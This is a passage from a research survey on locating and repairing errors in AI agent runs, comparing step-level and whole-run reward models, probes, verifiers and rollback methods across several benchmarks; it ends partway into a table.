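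In one TELBench run, for example, the agent had to identify a snooker match from details about the players. In the first span, it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking most of those details. In span 7, it used the winner's first professional year to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the simpler methods flagged only span 7, where the contradiction is plain, but DRIFT also flagged the first span when it used Claude or DeepSeek.

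The next table compares each model alone with the same model inside DRIFT. F1 combines precision and recall over faulty spans, and first-error accuracy is based on spans instead of steps.

| Model | F1 | First-error accuracy | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 → 50.5 | 10.3% → 23.7% | 5,649 → 17,812 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 → 52.5 | 14.9% → 20.8% | 5,988 → 17,653 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 → 54.9 | 11.3% → 24.1% | 14,307 → 22,643 |
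| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 → 48.4 | 15.7% → 19.9% | 11,182 → 53,043 |

Wang and colleagues report that DRIFT improves both error localisation and first-error accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The F1 scores for localisation support this, rising by as much as 33 points, but first-error accuracy rose by only 4 to 13 points and never exceeded 12% on the 400 hardest runs. DRIFT is therefore much better at finding the faulty parts of a run than at finding the first error.

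Extra computation alone doesn't explain DRIFT's gains over the model alone. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used slightly more tokens than DRIFT when both ran on GPT-5.4, but its F1 was only 37.7. Prompt wording may explain some of the gains. The model alone was prompted to give a sparse set of faulty spans, while DRIFT's second stage is prompted to give every serious doubt. This probably lowered the share of faulty spans the model found.

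Bi and colleagues check a run against rules instead of claims. Their system, AgentScope, converts the run into a graph of steps, each with a summary of its purpose, action and result. A language model then looks for ten types of failure, such as an action that doesn't match the purpose the agent has just stated. Finally, the system picks the failure that best explains the bad result.

With GPT-4o, AgentScope found the labelled step in 22.4% of the hand-crafted Who&When runs, compared with 17.2% for step-by-step reading. With GPT-5.1, it again scored 22.4%, slightly below the 24.1% for step-by-step reading. Bi and colleagues attribute this result to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope picks the most damaging one. That explanation is reasonable, but retrying a run requires knowing the first mistake.

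On 303 runs with planted failures, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found 31.4% of the failures, compared with 3.3% for all-at-once and 1.3% for step-by-step. The test favours AgentScope because the team planted the same ten types of failure that it looks for. Its checks are also slow, taking about 25 seconds for a four-step run, and about 750 seconds and 242 model calls for a 120-step run.

### Checking the environment

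DRIFT can compare a claim only with evidence in the record. If a tool returns a plausible but wrong value, a claim based on it will appear to have direct support. DataPRM, the data-analysis PRM from *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, can get evidence from outside the record by running its own code in the agent's environment.

It mainly targets silent errors, in which code runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. In one example, an agent had to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The code ran, the program confirmed that it had saved the image, and the agent moved on, but the zone was missing from the image. A PRM given only the text accepted the step.

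To score a step, DataPRM receives the run so far, its own earlier scores and the reasons for them. It selects a check, writes code for it and reads the output, repeating this if necessary. It can also send a question about an image or a document to another model. It then gives one of its three scores with a short explanation. For the map, it could open the saved image and check whether the zone is there. In the roaming run, the equivalent check would be to look up whether roaming is on for line A.

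The team tested DataPRM by having it choose among 16 runs per task on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions.

| How the team chose a run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DataPRM (4 billion parameters) | 40.9% |
| The agent's own model, scoring its own runs | 39.8% |
| Majority vote | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 29.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 450 questions, which would make DataPRM's lead over majority voting 13 questions. DataPRM is much smaller than the agent's own model, which has 235 billion parameters. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM picked a successful run for 25.6% and majority voting for 23.1%, a difference of two tasks. An agent trained using DataPRM's scores reached 78.7% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another, higher than an agent trained only on final results.

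Access to the environment accounts for a small part of the DABStep result. When choosing among 16 runs, a version of DataPRM that only reasoned about the text reached 38.9%, and a version that could also run code reached 39.8%. With four runs to choose from, the gap was wider, at 33.8% versus 36.7%. The team measured only how well DataPRM ranks runs, not how accurately it finds the first error. Inspecting the environment may help most with locating errors, because a silent error leaves little trace in the text, but this is untested.

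Each check used about 21,500 tokens, three times as many as GenPRM, a larger model that judges only the text. A check took 25 seconds, or 3.3 seconds when the team ran many in parallel, using separate copies of the file system. The copies also improve safety, because a verifier that runs code in the live environment could itself cause damage.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model may contain information that a step is wrong even when its answer doesn't name that step. Zheng and colleagues looked for this information in seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

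They used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. The model reads a failed run, and the probe takes the hidden state *x* at the end of each step and computes

score = w · x + b.

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that steps labelled as failing score high and all other steps score low. In a new run, the highest-scoring step is the predicted failing step. A probe is in effect a minimal discriminative PRM, and training it leaves the language model unchanged.

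A probe on Qwen 7B found the failing step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs, compared with 14.3% for the model's best prompt. On the hand-crafted runs, the probe found it in 28.6%, compared with 7.1% for the prompt. Probes also outperformed prompts for the other six models.

The team then tried to get this information into the model's written answer with a method they call grafting. It works on attention heads, the parts of the model that determine which earlier text influences each new token:

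1. Use labelled runs to find "locator" heads, which focus on the failing step when the model is about to answer.
2. Find "writer" heads, which have the most influence on the step number that the model writes.
3. On a new run, let the locator heads vote for a step.
4. Adjust the writer heads to make that step's number more likely.

Grafting raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs to 30.2%, about twice the best prompt's but well below the probe's. On the hand-crafted runs, its accuracy with grafting was only 10.7%.

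Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about the failing step than their answers reveal. The probe apparently got 30 of the 63 short runs right and the best prompt 9, which is too large a gap to be luck. But the probe had the advantage of training on labelled failures from the same dataset. It could have learned patterns in the labels, such as their tendency to fall early in a run or on certain agents. The study didn't test a probe given only each step's position and the agent's name, which would show how much these patterns help. The team also doesn't explain how it chose which of the model's layers to report. If it chose the layer by its test results, the probe's accuracy is somewhat inflated.

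The grafting result is better evidence that the model itself uses some of this information, since the locator heads already focus on the failing step before any intervention. However, grafting still needs labelled runs to select those heads. The 28 hand-crafted test runs are too few to support a strong conclusion, because grafting beats the best prompt by only one run.

Several frontier models, given only a prompt, did slightly better on the short runs than Qwen 7B's probe, so the study doesn't show that small models can match large ones at finding errors. It also doesn't show that frontier models have a similar gap between the errors a probe could detect and the errors they report, because probing requires access to a model's internal state. Still, the study gives developers with an open-weight model and some labelled failures a good reason to train a small classifier before spending more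 time on prompts.

### Small models trained for the task

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a run as a sequence of vectors instead of using a judge. An embedding model converts each step and the name of the agent that took it into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A small network processes the sequence forwards and backwards, so the representation of step 4 can reflect the complaint at step 9. An attention layer compares every pair of steps and gives extra weight to pairs by similar agents.

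The network gives each step *t* of a run with *T* steps a score ℓₜ, and StepFinder adjusts it in two ways:

final score = ℓₜ + βΔₜ − γ(t − 1)/(T − 1).

Here Δₜ measures how sharply the run changes around step *t*, and the last term favours early steps. For the hand-crafted runs, γ was 0.75. In a ten-step run, this lowers the score of step 4 by 0.25 and that of step 9 by 0.67, so step 4 ranks higher if the two are otherwise equal.

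For training data, a language model rewrote real failures into about 4,200 new ones, each with a different error at a known step. The table shows how often StepFinder and two other methods found the labelled step in Who&When's natural failures without being given the correct answer. AgenTracer is a language model fine-tuned for this task with reinforcement learning, and CDC-MAS analyses cause and effect between steps. Zhu and colleagues took the results for these two from the original papers.

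| Method | Short runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best reading order | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| CDC-MAS | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |

StepFinder and AgenTracer were both trained on artificial failures, and their results suggest that training on planted errors can improve step location in natural runs, at least compared with prompting GPT-4o. Current frontier models are more accurate than any method in the table, so the main reason to use a small model is now its lower cost.

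StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short run, compared with 2.92 seconds for GPT-4o reading the whole run at once and 26.18 seconds for GPT-4o reading it step by step. On the longer, hand-crafted runs, StepFinder took 3.56 seconds and the all-at-once method took 3.92, so the advertised 79% saving applies only to short runs. StepFinder also writes no text in either case, which saves output tokens.

The accuracy figures are probably too high. Zhu and colleagues tuned StepFinder separately for the short and the hand-crafted runs, ended up with very different settings, and don't describe a separate set of runs for choosing them. The preference for early steps also suits this dataset. Accuracy fell by almost three points on both groups without it, but it could make results worse on a dataset where errors come later.

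StepFinder can also return a short list of candidate steps. Versions tuned for this purpose ranked the labelled step in their top three in 64.8% of the short runs and 35.1% of the hand-crafted ones. A system that can restore the environment would need far fewer rollouts if it tested only those three steps instead of every step in the run.

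## Step scores and whole-run scores compared on the same tasks

Besides locating an error, a system can use step scores to choose the agent's next action or the best of several finished runs. Whole-run scores can also rank finished runs, so the two can be compared directly on that task. In mathematics, Uesato and colleagues found little difference on easier problems, but Lightman and colleagues later found that step labels clearly improved the choice among finished solutions. Several teams have since run similar comparisons on agents.

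### Choosing among eight research runs

Fan and colleagues had five model judges choose one of eight runs for each task from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. They prompted each judge to label every step and then mark the run as a success or failure, so a single reading gives both step scores and a whole-run score.

The comparison covered four rules for selecting a run. The simplest selects the first run the judge labels successful. Two others use only the step labels. One selects the run with the most +1 steps, and the other selects the run with the highest share of +1 steps. The fourth rule keeps the runs the judge labels successful, then uses the step labels to choose among them.

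| Selection rule | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the run | 37.7% | 35.9% | 47.2% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Most +1 steps | 41.5% | 45.3% | 37.7% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Highest share of +1 steps | 47.2% | 49.1% | 45.3% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Verdict, then steps | 43.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 64.2% | 58.5% |

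Majority voting was right 49.1% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

The combined rule beat the verdict alone with every judge. Among the stronger judges, the thinking version of DeepSeek gained the most, at 7.6 points, but that is only four tasks if the test had 53. With this judge, step labels alone did slightly worse than the verdict alone.

The two Qwen judges gained most from using step labels alone. Their verdicts were less accurate than majority voting, and using the share of +1 steps instead raised their totals by five and seven tasks. They may be poor at checking a final answer but still able to identify the run with more sensible work. The non-thinking DeepSeek, however, lost one task with the share and five with the count.

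The share of good steps did better than the count of good steps with all five judges, probably because a longer run can accumulate more good steps even if it fails. A failed 12-step run with five good steps scores higher than a clean four-step run by count (5 to 4), but lower by share (42% to 100%). *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for training agents that operate computers, averages step scores for the same reason.

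The comparison puts whole-run scoring at a disadvantage, because a yes-or-no verdict can't rank the runs it accepts. If a judge accepts four runs, the rule takes the first. A finer whole-run score might break such ties as well as step labels do. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes one that averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 14 and 0.4 to 15, the result is 14.4. The method reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of terminal tasks. Fan and colleagues did not include a score of this kind in their comparison.

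The combined rule's success also depends on carrying errors forward. Without carry-forward, the thinking DeepSeek and Gemini did worse than with their verdicts alone, while the non-thinking DeepSeek improved slightly. Carry-forward probably matters because it magnifies the effect of each flagged error. Flagging only step 4 of a ten-step run leaves 90% of its steps labelled +1, but flagging every step from step 4 onwards leaves 30%. This helps when the error is real but hurts when the judge has raised a false alarm.

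Across the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, accuracy in judging steps and accuracy in judging final results had a correlation of 0.81, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about two thirds of the variation between models (0.81² ≈ 0.66). General ability could explain much of this, since a more capable model should do better at both. Each model also gives both judgments in the same answer, and a model that has just marked most steps as wrong will probably call the run a failure. The correlation therefore doesn't show that improving one skill would improve the other. TIPS tested that more directly by training on final results, and its gains in finding errors on agent runs were small.

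### Three reward models for the same agent

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares three reward models that learn from different amounts of step information. The agent and all three reward models use Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

The explicit model learns prefix values from a tree search. The search repeatedly picks a promising prefix, tries several next actions, completes the task from each and averages the results. At each branching point, it follows the branch with the highest

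V + c × √(ln N / (1 + n)).

Here *V* is the branch's average result so far, *n* is the number of times the search has visited the branch, *N* is the number of visits to the branching point, and *c* controls how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches. With *c* = 1 and *N* = 20, a branch with *V* = 0.6 and 15 visits gets 1.03, while one with *V* = 0.4 and two visits gets 1.40. The search therefore explores the second branch, despite its lower average, because it has had fewer visits.

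The implicit model learns only from the results of finished runs. Training adjusts a copy of the language model, and the score of action *a* after history *s* is

β × log(P_trained(a | s) / P_original(a | s)),

where β is a scaling constant. An action gets a positive score if training has made it more likely, so the model produces step scores although nobody labelled any steps.

The prompted judge has no reward training. It reads the candidate runs and picks one.

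The table shows average scores when each reward model chose among five runs. Depending on the task, the score measures either success or the share of the task completed.

| Task | Single run | Explicit | Implicit | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Household tasks | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| Science experiments | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
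| Grid-world instructions | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Text adventures | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Planning games | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Looking up data with tools | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Making changes with tools | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Overall | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

The explicit model scored highest of the three on every task except looking up data, where the prompted judge led by one point. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the agent first, the explicit and implicit models tied at 94.8% on household tasks, compared with 71.6% for a single run. Outcome labels can therefore be enough on some tasks.

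On planning games, all three did worse than a single run. The single run always used the agent's most likely output, while the five candidates came from random sampling, which may have made them worse on average. A random pick among the five would have been a better baseline.

The study is better evidence about training labels than about step scores. When the explicit model scores a finished run, it estimates that run's value, as an ORM does. Learning from intermediate points apparently made it better at scoring whole runs, but the study doesn't compare it with an ordinary ORM trained in the same way on final results. The amount of training data probably doesn't fully explain its lead, because the explicit model reached 57.6 overall with only about 4,000 training examples.

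The three also responded differently when Xia and colleagues increased the number of candidate runs on planning games from 8 to 128. The explicit model kept improving, while the implicit model eventually got worse. The prompted judge gained little, partly because the larger sets of runs no longer fit in its context.

The explicit model also worked with agents whose runs it had never seen. It raised the overall score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent from 62.4 to 74.9. But with a Qwen agent, its choices lowered the score for looking up data from 80.0 to 48.3. A good average therefore does not rule out a serious failure on one combination of agent and task.

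### Choosing the next action

Web-Shepherd, the PRM that scores web actions against a checklist of subgoals, chooses an action before the agent takes it, which a whole-run score can't do. Kim and colleagues argue that this is necessary on the web. A model can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and submit the best, but an agent that tries eight times to book a flight may buy eight nonrefundable tickets.

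The argument is convincing for the purchase itself. But most of a booking is searching and filling in forms, so an agent could prepare several bookings, stop before payment and use a whole-run score to choose which one to complete.

Kim and colleagues first tested whether PRMs could rank one correct action above four wrong ones. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd ranked the correct action first at every step in 85.0% of runs. GPT-4o did so in 15.0%, even with a checklist. These percentages are multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 runs were tested, but the gap is very large.

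The PRM then chose among five proposed actions at each step on 165 WebArena tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.5%, a gain of 18 tasks. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own proposals, it reached 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one. A poor step judge can therefore lower the success rate, since it influences every action.

This experiment doesn't show that step scores beat whole-run scores, because all its judges scored steps. The simulated websites can be reset, so the experiment could have included best-of-N with an ORM for comparison. *WebArbiter* criticises checklist-based PRMs as brittle because they can fail when a page's layout changes and can approve actions that only look correct.

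*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used the same critic to choose both actions and finished runs. The critic learned from the final results of 80,000 software runs and estimates the agent's chance of success after a proposed action. A finished run's score is the critic's estimate for its last action. The table shows success rates on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent could start again if a run ended without a submitted solution.

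| Use of the critic | Fine-tuned Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Choose each action from four | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Choose among five runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Using the critic to guide each step and using it to choose among finished runs helped the Qwen agent equally, while choosing among runs was slightly better for GPT-4o. Doing both was clearly better than doing either alone for both agents, so the two uses seem to fix partly different failures. However, choosing actions that the critic scores highly also raises its scores for runs that go on to fail, which makes its final choice less reliable.

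Xia and colleagues also used their explicit model during the run, in a beam search that kept the five best branches and tried five actions from each. The search scored 63.3 overall, compared with 61.5 for choosing among five finished runs. It did better on five tasks and worse on four.

### Software agents in 2026

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers of finished and unfinished runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with eight candidates per task.

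One whole-run verifier, from *SWE-RM* (2025), reads the full run and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the agent solved the task. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of both answers. Agentic Rubrics writes a list of criteria for each task, and Adaptive Rubrics writes its list after looking at the candidate runs.

OpenHands Critic scores unfinished runs and was trained on final test results. The team's own method, CER, compares several unfinished runs, generates criteria that distinguish them and continues only the most promising. Both methods count as PRMs here because they score unfinished runs.

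| Verifier | Part of the run it reads | Success, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Success, Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens per task, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 58.6% | 64.5% | 3.2 million |
| OpenHands Critic | First 60 steps | 60.4% | 63.4% | 7.9 million |
| SWE-RM | All | 61.6% | 67.6% | 25.7 million |
| Agentic Rubrics | All | 62.8% | 65.6% | 25.5 million |
| Adaptive Rubrics | All | 63.4% | 69.4% | 26.0 million |
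| CER | First 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% | 9.1 million |
| Perfect selector | All | 76.2% | 78.6% | 25.2 million |

SWE-RM, the whole-run verifier, performed best among the trained models. It outperformed OpenHands Critic at every cutoff the team tested, from 20 to 80 steps, though it also received more of each run as input.

CER did best overall, but it had two advantages over the whole-run verifiers. It influenced which runs the agent continued, so it did not choose from the same finished runs as they did. It also used lessons that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the verified results of other benchmark tasks, and Adaptive Rubrics did not have those lessons. The experiment therefore shows that an early score can work well, but not how much scoring early contributed to the result. The 2.0-point lead with Qwen also amounts to only ten tasks.

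Ties were again a problem for some whole-run scores. Agentic Rubrics gave its highest score to more than one run in 57.2% of Nemotron's tasks and 88.8% of Qwen's.

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent result in favour of outcome scoring. It compares two step-level critics with two outcome verifiers in the same software, with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. When a critic or verifier found a problem, it sent feedback and the agent continued; none of the four chose among runs. The step-level critics reviewed the run every few turns and after events such as repeated failures. The outcome verifiers, adapted from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* and Agentic Rubrics, reviewed the solution only when the agent tried to finish or had stopped making progress after its last edit.

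On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent solved 65.9% of tasks alone, 68.9% and 70.0% with the two step-level critics, and 71.2% and 71.9% with the two outcome verifiers. Both outcome verifiers also beat both step-level critics on the other two benchmarks. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that outcome verifiers work better. One step-level critic was also at a disadvantage because its developers built it to guide a search over many branches, and here it had only one run to work on.

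Opera, the team's own system, reviews the agent during the run and checks whether each problem it raised has been solved. It had the highest average on all three benchmarks, including 73.8% on Terminal-Bench, but it beat the best outcome verifier by at most 1.9 points.

The names of these methods can be misleading. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a "process reward model" for software agents that gives one score to a completed run, based on how well the agent searched, edited and tested. This model is an ORM under the definitions used here.

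Whole-run scores may have an advantage when runs are long. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues, from theory and experiments on written reasoning, that the risk of error in step-based scoring grows with the number of steps. For agents that operate computers, *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers judgments of both single steps and whole runs, but doing well on a benchmark doesn't show which kind of score would choose better runs.

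### Verifier calls

The number of verifier calls depends mainly on whether the system acts during the run or after it. The table gives rough numbers for a 30-step task, assuming one call per proposed action or per finished run.

| Use | Agent runs | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first error by reading one failed run | 1 | 1 |
| Choose among eight finished runs | 8 | 8 |
| Choose each action from five | 1 | 150 |
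| Choose each action from four in each of five runs, then choose a run | 5 | 600 |
| Beam search with 25 proposals per step | 5 branches | 750 |

Labelling every step of a finished run doesn't have to take extra calls, since Fan and colleagues' judges gave the step labels and the verdict in one answer. The agent can also use far more tokens than the verifier. In Yao and colleagues' test with Nemotron, generating eight full runs took 25.2 million tokens per task, and scoring them with SWE-RM added only about 0.5 million. Zainullina and colleagues point out that proposing several actions at a step mostly adds output tokens, while rereading the history takes the most compute in a long run. If the verifier is small, choosing among proposed actions at each step can therefore take less compute than generating several full runs, even with the many verifier calls.

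### Choosing a run and finding its first error

None of these experiments tested whether the scorer that was best at choosing successful runs could also find the first error. Fan and colleagues' results for GAIA suggest that it might not. DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost the same first-error accuracy with thinking (49.2%) as without it (48.0%), and its step accuracy was slightly lower with thinking. Yet under the combined rule, it chose a successful run for 64.2% of tasks with thinking and 49.1% without. Gemini had a higher first-error accuracy than either version (53.2%) but chose a successful run less often than DeepSeek with thinking.

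Some judging errors that would ruin a retry don't affect the choice between runs. If a judge flags step 7 of the roaming run instead of step 4, the run still ranks below a clean one, but a retry from step 7 would keep the mistake made at step 4.

Choosing an action is easier in another way, because the candidates all come from the same point in the task. Yao and colleagues show that a score used for this type of comparison can equal the prefix value plus an arbitrary offset, as long as all the candidates share it:

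score = V(hₜ) + bₜ.

The offset *b*ₜ cancels when the system compares candidates at the same step, but not when it compares scores from different steps to find a drop. Suppose the prefix value stays at 0.60 from step 3 to step 4, while the offset changes from +0.10 to −0.20. The score falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and a rule that picks the largest drop could send the agent back to a step where nothing went wrong.

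## Whether going back to the error rescues the run

Going back to the first error is worthwhile only if the agent does better on the second try and uses less compute than a fresh run would. Most benchmarks for finding errors check only whether the error was located and don't test whether going back to it helps.

### Fixing a mistake whose location is known

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding errors and fixing them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 written solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or closing a sequence of nested brackets, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. The best of the five models they tested, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for 52.9% of solutions. People without special training labelled four of the five kinds of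 puzzle and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

The team then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake, with no hint about what had gone wrong. The model kept the earlier steps, rewrote the faulty one until it got a different version (with at most eight tries), and finished the solution from there. As a control, the team also sent the model back to a random step.

| Puzzle | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
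|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Nested brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Going back to the true location of the error fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as going back to a random location. The ratio was highest for the bracket puzzles, which have the longest solutions, so a random choice rarely lands on the mistake. For every type of puzzle, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the true location was used.

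Going back can also turn a right answer wrong, because some solutions contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. This happened to up to 11.4% of right answers when the true location of the mistake was used. Tyen and colleagues simulated less accurate locators and found that, on most puzzles, the gains outweighed the losses once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. An agent system that checks the result first can avoid this harm by retrying only failed runs, so its locator may not need to be nearly as accurate.

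### Feedback and a new attempt

*AgentDebug*, released in 2025, applies the same idea to agents. It classifies errors by the part of the agent's work they affect, such as memory, planning or action. It then looks for the step that caused the run to fail and gives the agent targeted feedback for a new attempt. This raised task success by up to 26%.

Later tools follow a similar pattern. *AgentDebugX* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) describes a loop that detects a failure, attributes it to a step, proposes a recovery and reruns the agent. *CUADebug* (2026), for agents that operate computers, gives the agent the suspected step, the evidence and a correction before the rerun.

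We can't credit these gains to knowing the error's location alone, because the agent also learns what went wrong and gets another attempt. A fair test would compare three retries of the same failed run: one with no diagnosis, one with only the location, and one with the full feedback.

*CausalFlow* repaired a substantial fraction of failed runs by changing individual steps and rerunning what followed. Many failures therefore don't require a new run, though some of the same tasks might also have succeeded on a fresh attempt. *PIVOT* (2026), however, argues that blindly rerunning an agent tends to reproduce the same errors. In its analysis of failures, the most common problem was that the agent ignored information it already had. For such failures, telling the agent what it overlooked could matter more than where it restarts.

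### Restarting from a block of steps

If a system restarts from a step after the mistake, the mistake stays in the run. Feng and colleagues try to reduce this risk with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Their set is a contiguous block of steps, and the run restarts from the first step in the block.

Their main version for retries works as follows:

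1. A model gives each step a score for how likely it is to contain the decisive error.
2. The score of a block that runs from step *j* to the end is the sum of its step scores divided by the length of the run.
3. For each of *n* calibration runs, in which the decisive error is known, the system computes the score of the block that starts at the error.
4. It sorts these *n* scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position *k* as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and 1 − α is the chosen probability.
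5. In a new run, it extends the block backwards from the last step for as long as the score stays at or below the threshold.

With nine calibration runs and a target of 80%, *k* is 8. If the new run is similar to the calibration runs, the score of the block starting at the new run's error is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. It then has an 8/10 chance of being among the eight lowest, and when it is, the block reaches back to the error.

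Suppose steps 2 to 10 of the roaming run have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.165. The block from step 3 onwards scores 1.6 / 10 = 0.16, and the block from step 2 onwards scores 0.17. The system would restart at step 3, one step before the mistake.

The guarantee holds on average over many runs, so it doesn't mean that every block has an 80% chance of containing the error. It also assumes that each failure has a single decisive error and that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so a guarantee calibrated on mathematics wouldn't apply to customer service.

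The block can also be too wide to save much work. On the natural failures in Who&When, with a target of 80% and GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, this version removed only 12% of the steps on average. A mirrored version, which trims steps from the end, removed 31% because errors in that dataset tend to come early. But its block always begins at step 1, so restarting from the beginning of the block means repeating the whole run.

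Feng and colleagues tested retries on grade-school mathematics, using runs with planted errors and the scorer trained on such errors. They sampled 100 runs from each of three groups, which differed in where most of the errors fell. On the retry, the agents also received the failed attempt and a warning not to repeat its mistakes.

| Position of most errors | Success from the single likeliest step | Success from the start of the block |
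|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Middle | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Late | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.04 to 0.05, so the block method showed no clear advantage. The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a plain restart from the beginning. In the early group, the block method redid 90% of the steps. Runs in this dataset average 8.5 steps, so it saved less than one step per run compared with a full restart.

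Going back far enough did not clearly help either. In the middle group, another method, which can pick non-contiguous steps, went back at least as far as the error in 95% of runs, compared with 81% for the block method. It succeeded less often, at 0.59 versus 0.68, but that difference could be noise. Planted errors also make a retry look easier than it would be after a natural failure, because the agents were told to make the mistake the first time and the retry prompt leaves that instruction out.

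### Knowing the location without going back

Dokme and colleagues tested how much an agent benefits from information about an error that it cannot roll back. In SecondChance, 12 models continued from checkpoints saved just after an agent had made a natural error, with the damage left in place. There were 129 checkpoints, and GPT-6.1-sol ran on the 75 from τ²-Bench and BFCL.

| Help given to the model | Errors corrected, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol |
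|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 21% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 21% |
| The faulty action | 2% | 27% |
| A description of the error and a repair plan | 11% | 43% |

Knowing which action was wrong made almost no difference for most models. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which corrected 24% of errors on the τ²-Bench checkpoints without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the error's location and 42% with a plan. None of the other 11 models corrected any of these errors without a plan.

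The rates are low partly because some errors may have no fix. The team demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 cannot be fixed. Whether the other 57 can be fixed is uncertain. A complete recovery also requires finishing the task and, where there is a user, telling them about the error. On the fixable errors in τ²-Bench and BFCL, the best model still completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6.1-sol took 21 agent calls per complete recovery and Llama 3.3 70B took 415.

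These results cover locating the error without rollback, so they provide little evidence about whether rollback works. After step 4 of the roaming run, an agent without rollback has to realise that it changed the wrong line, turn roaming off there, enable it on line A and explain the mistake to the customer. After a rollback to before step 4, the agent only has to choose line A.

Some errors cause damage that no further action can repair. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 BFCL runs state by state, and in nine of them could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible. In all nine, that moment was the faulty action itself. If a copy of the simulated environment was saved before that action, the run could still restart from there.

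In one of their control experiments, which comes closer to a rollback, the software corrected the error before the model continued. The model later undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A likely reason is that the agent's history still reflected the old course of action.

Terminal agents repair errors more often, though far from reliably. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied what ten agents did after producing a complete solution. The agents' own checks exposed 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then repaired 49.4% of the errors they had detected. The repair rate ranged from 23.7% to 75.7% across agents. These rates are much higher than in SecondChance, perhaps because a failing check usually shows something about what is wrong and files are easy to edit.

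### Resuming from a checked prefix or starting over

*REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) compares going back to the error with starting over. A model writes a program that prints the moves for a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, and a simulator replays the moves until it reaches an illegal one. REPOT keeps the legal moves before it, gives the model the current position and the error, and prompts it for the remaining moves. The control discards everything and prompts the model for a new plan. Both methods use at most two model calls.

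| Model | One attempt | New plan after a failure | Repair after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
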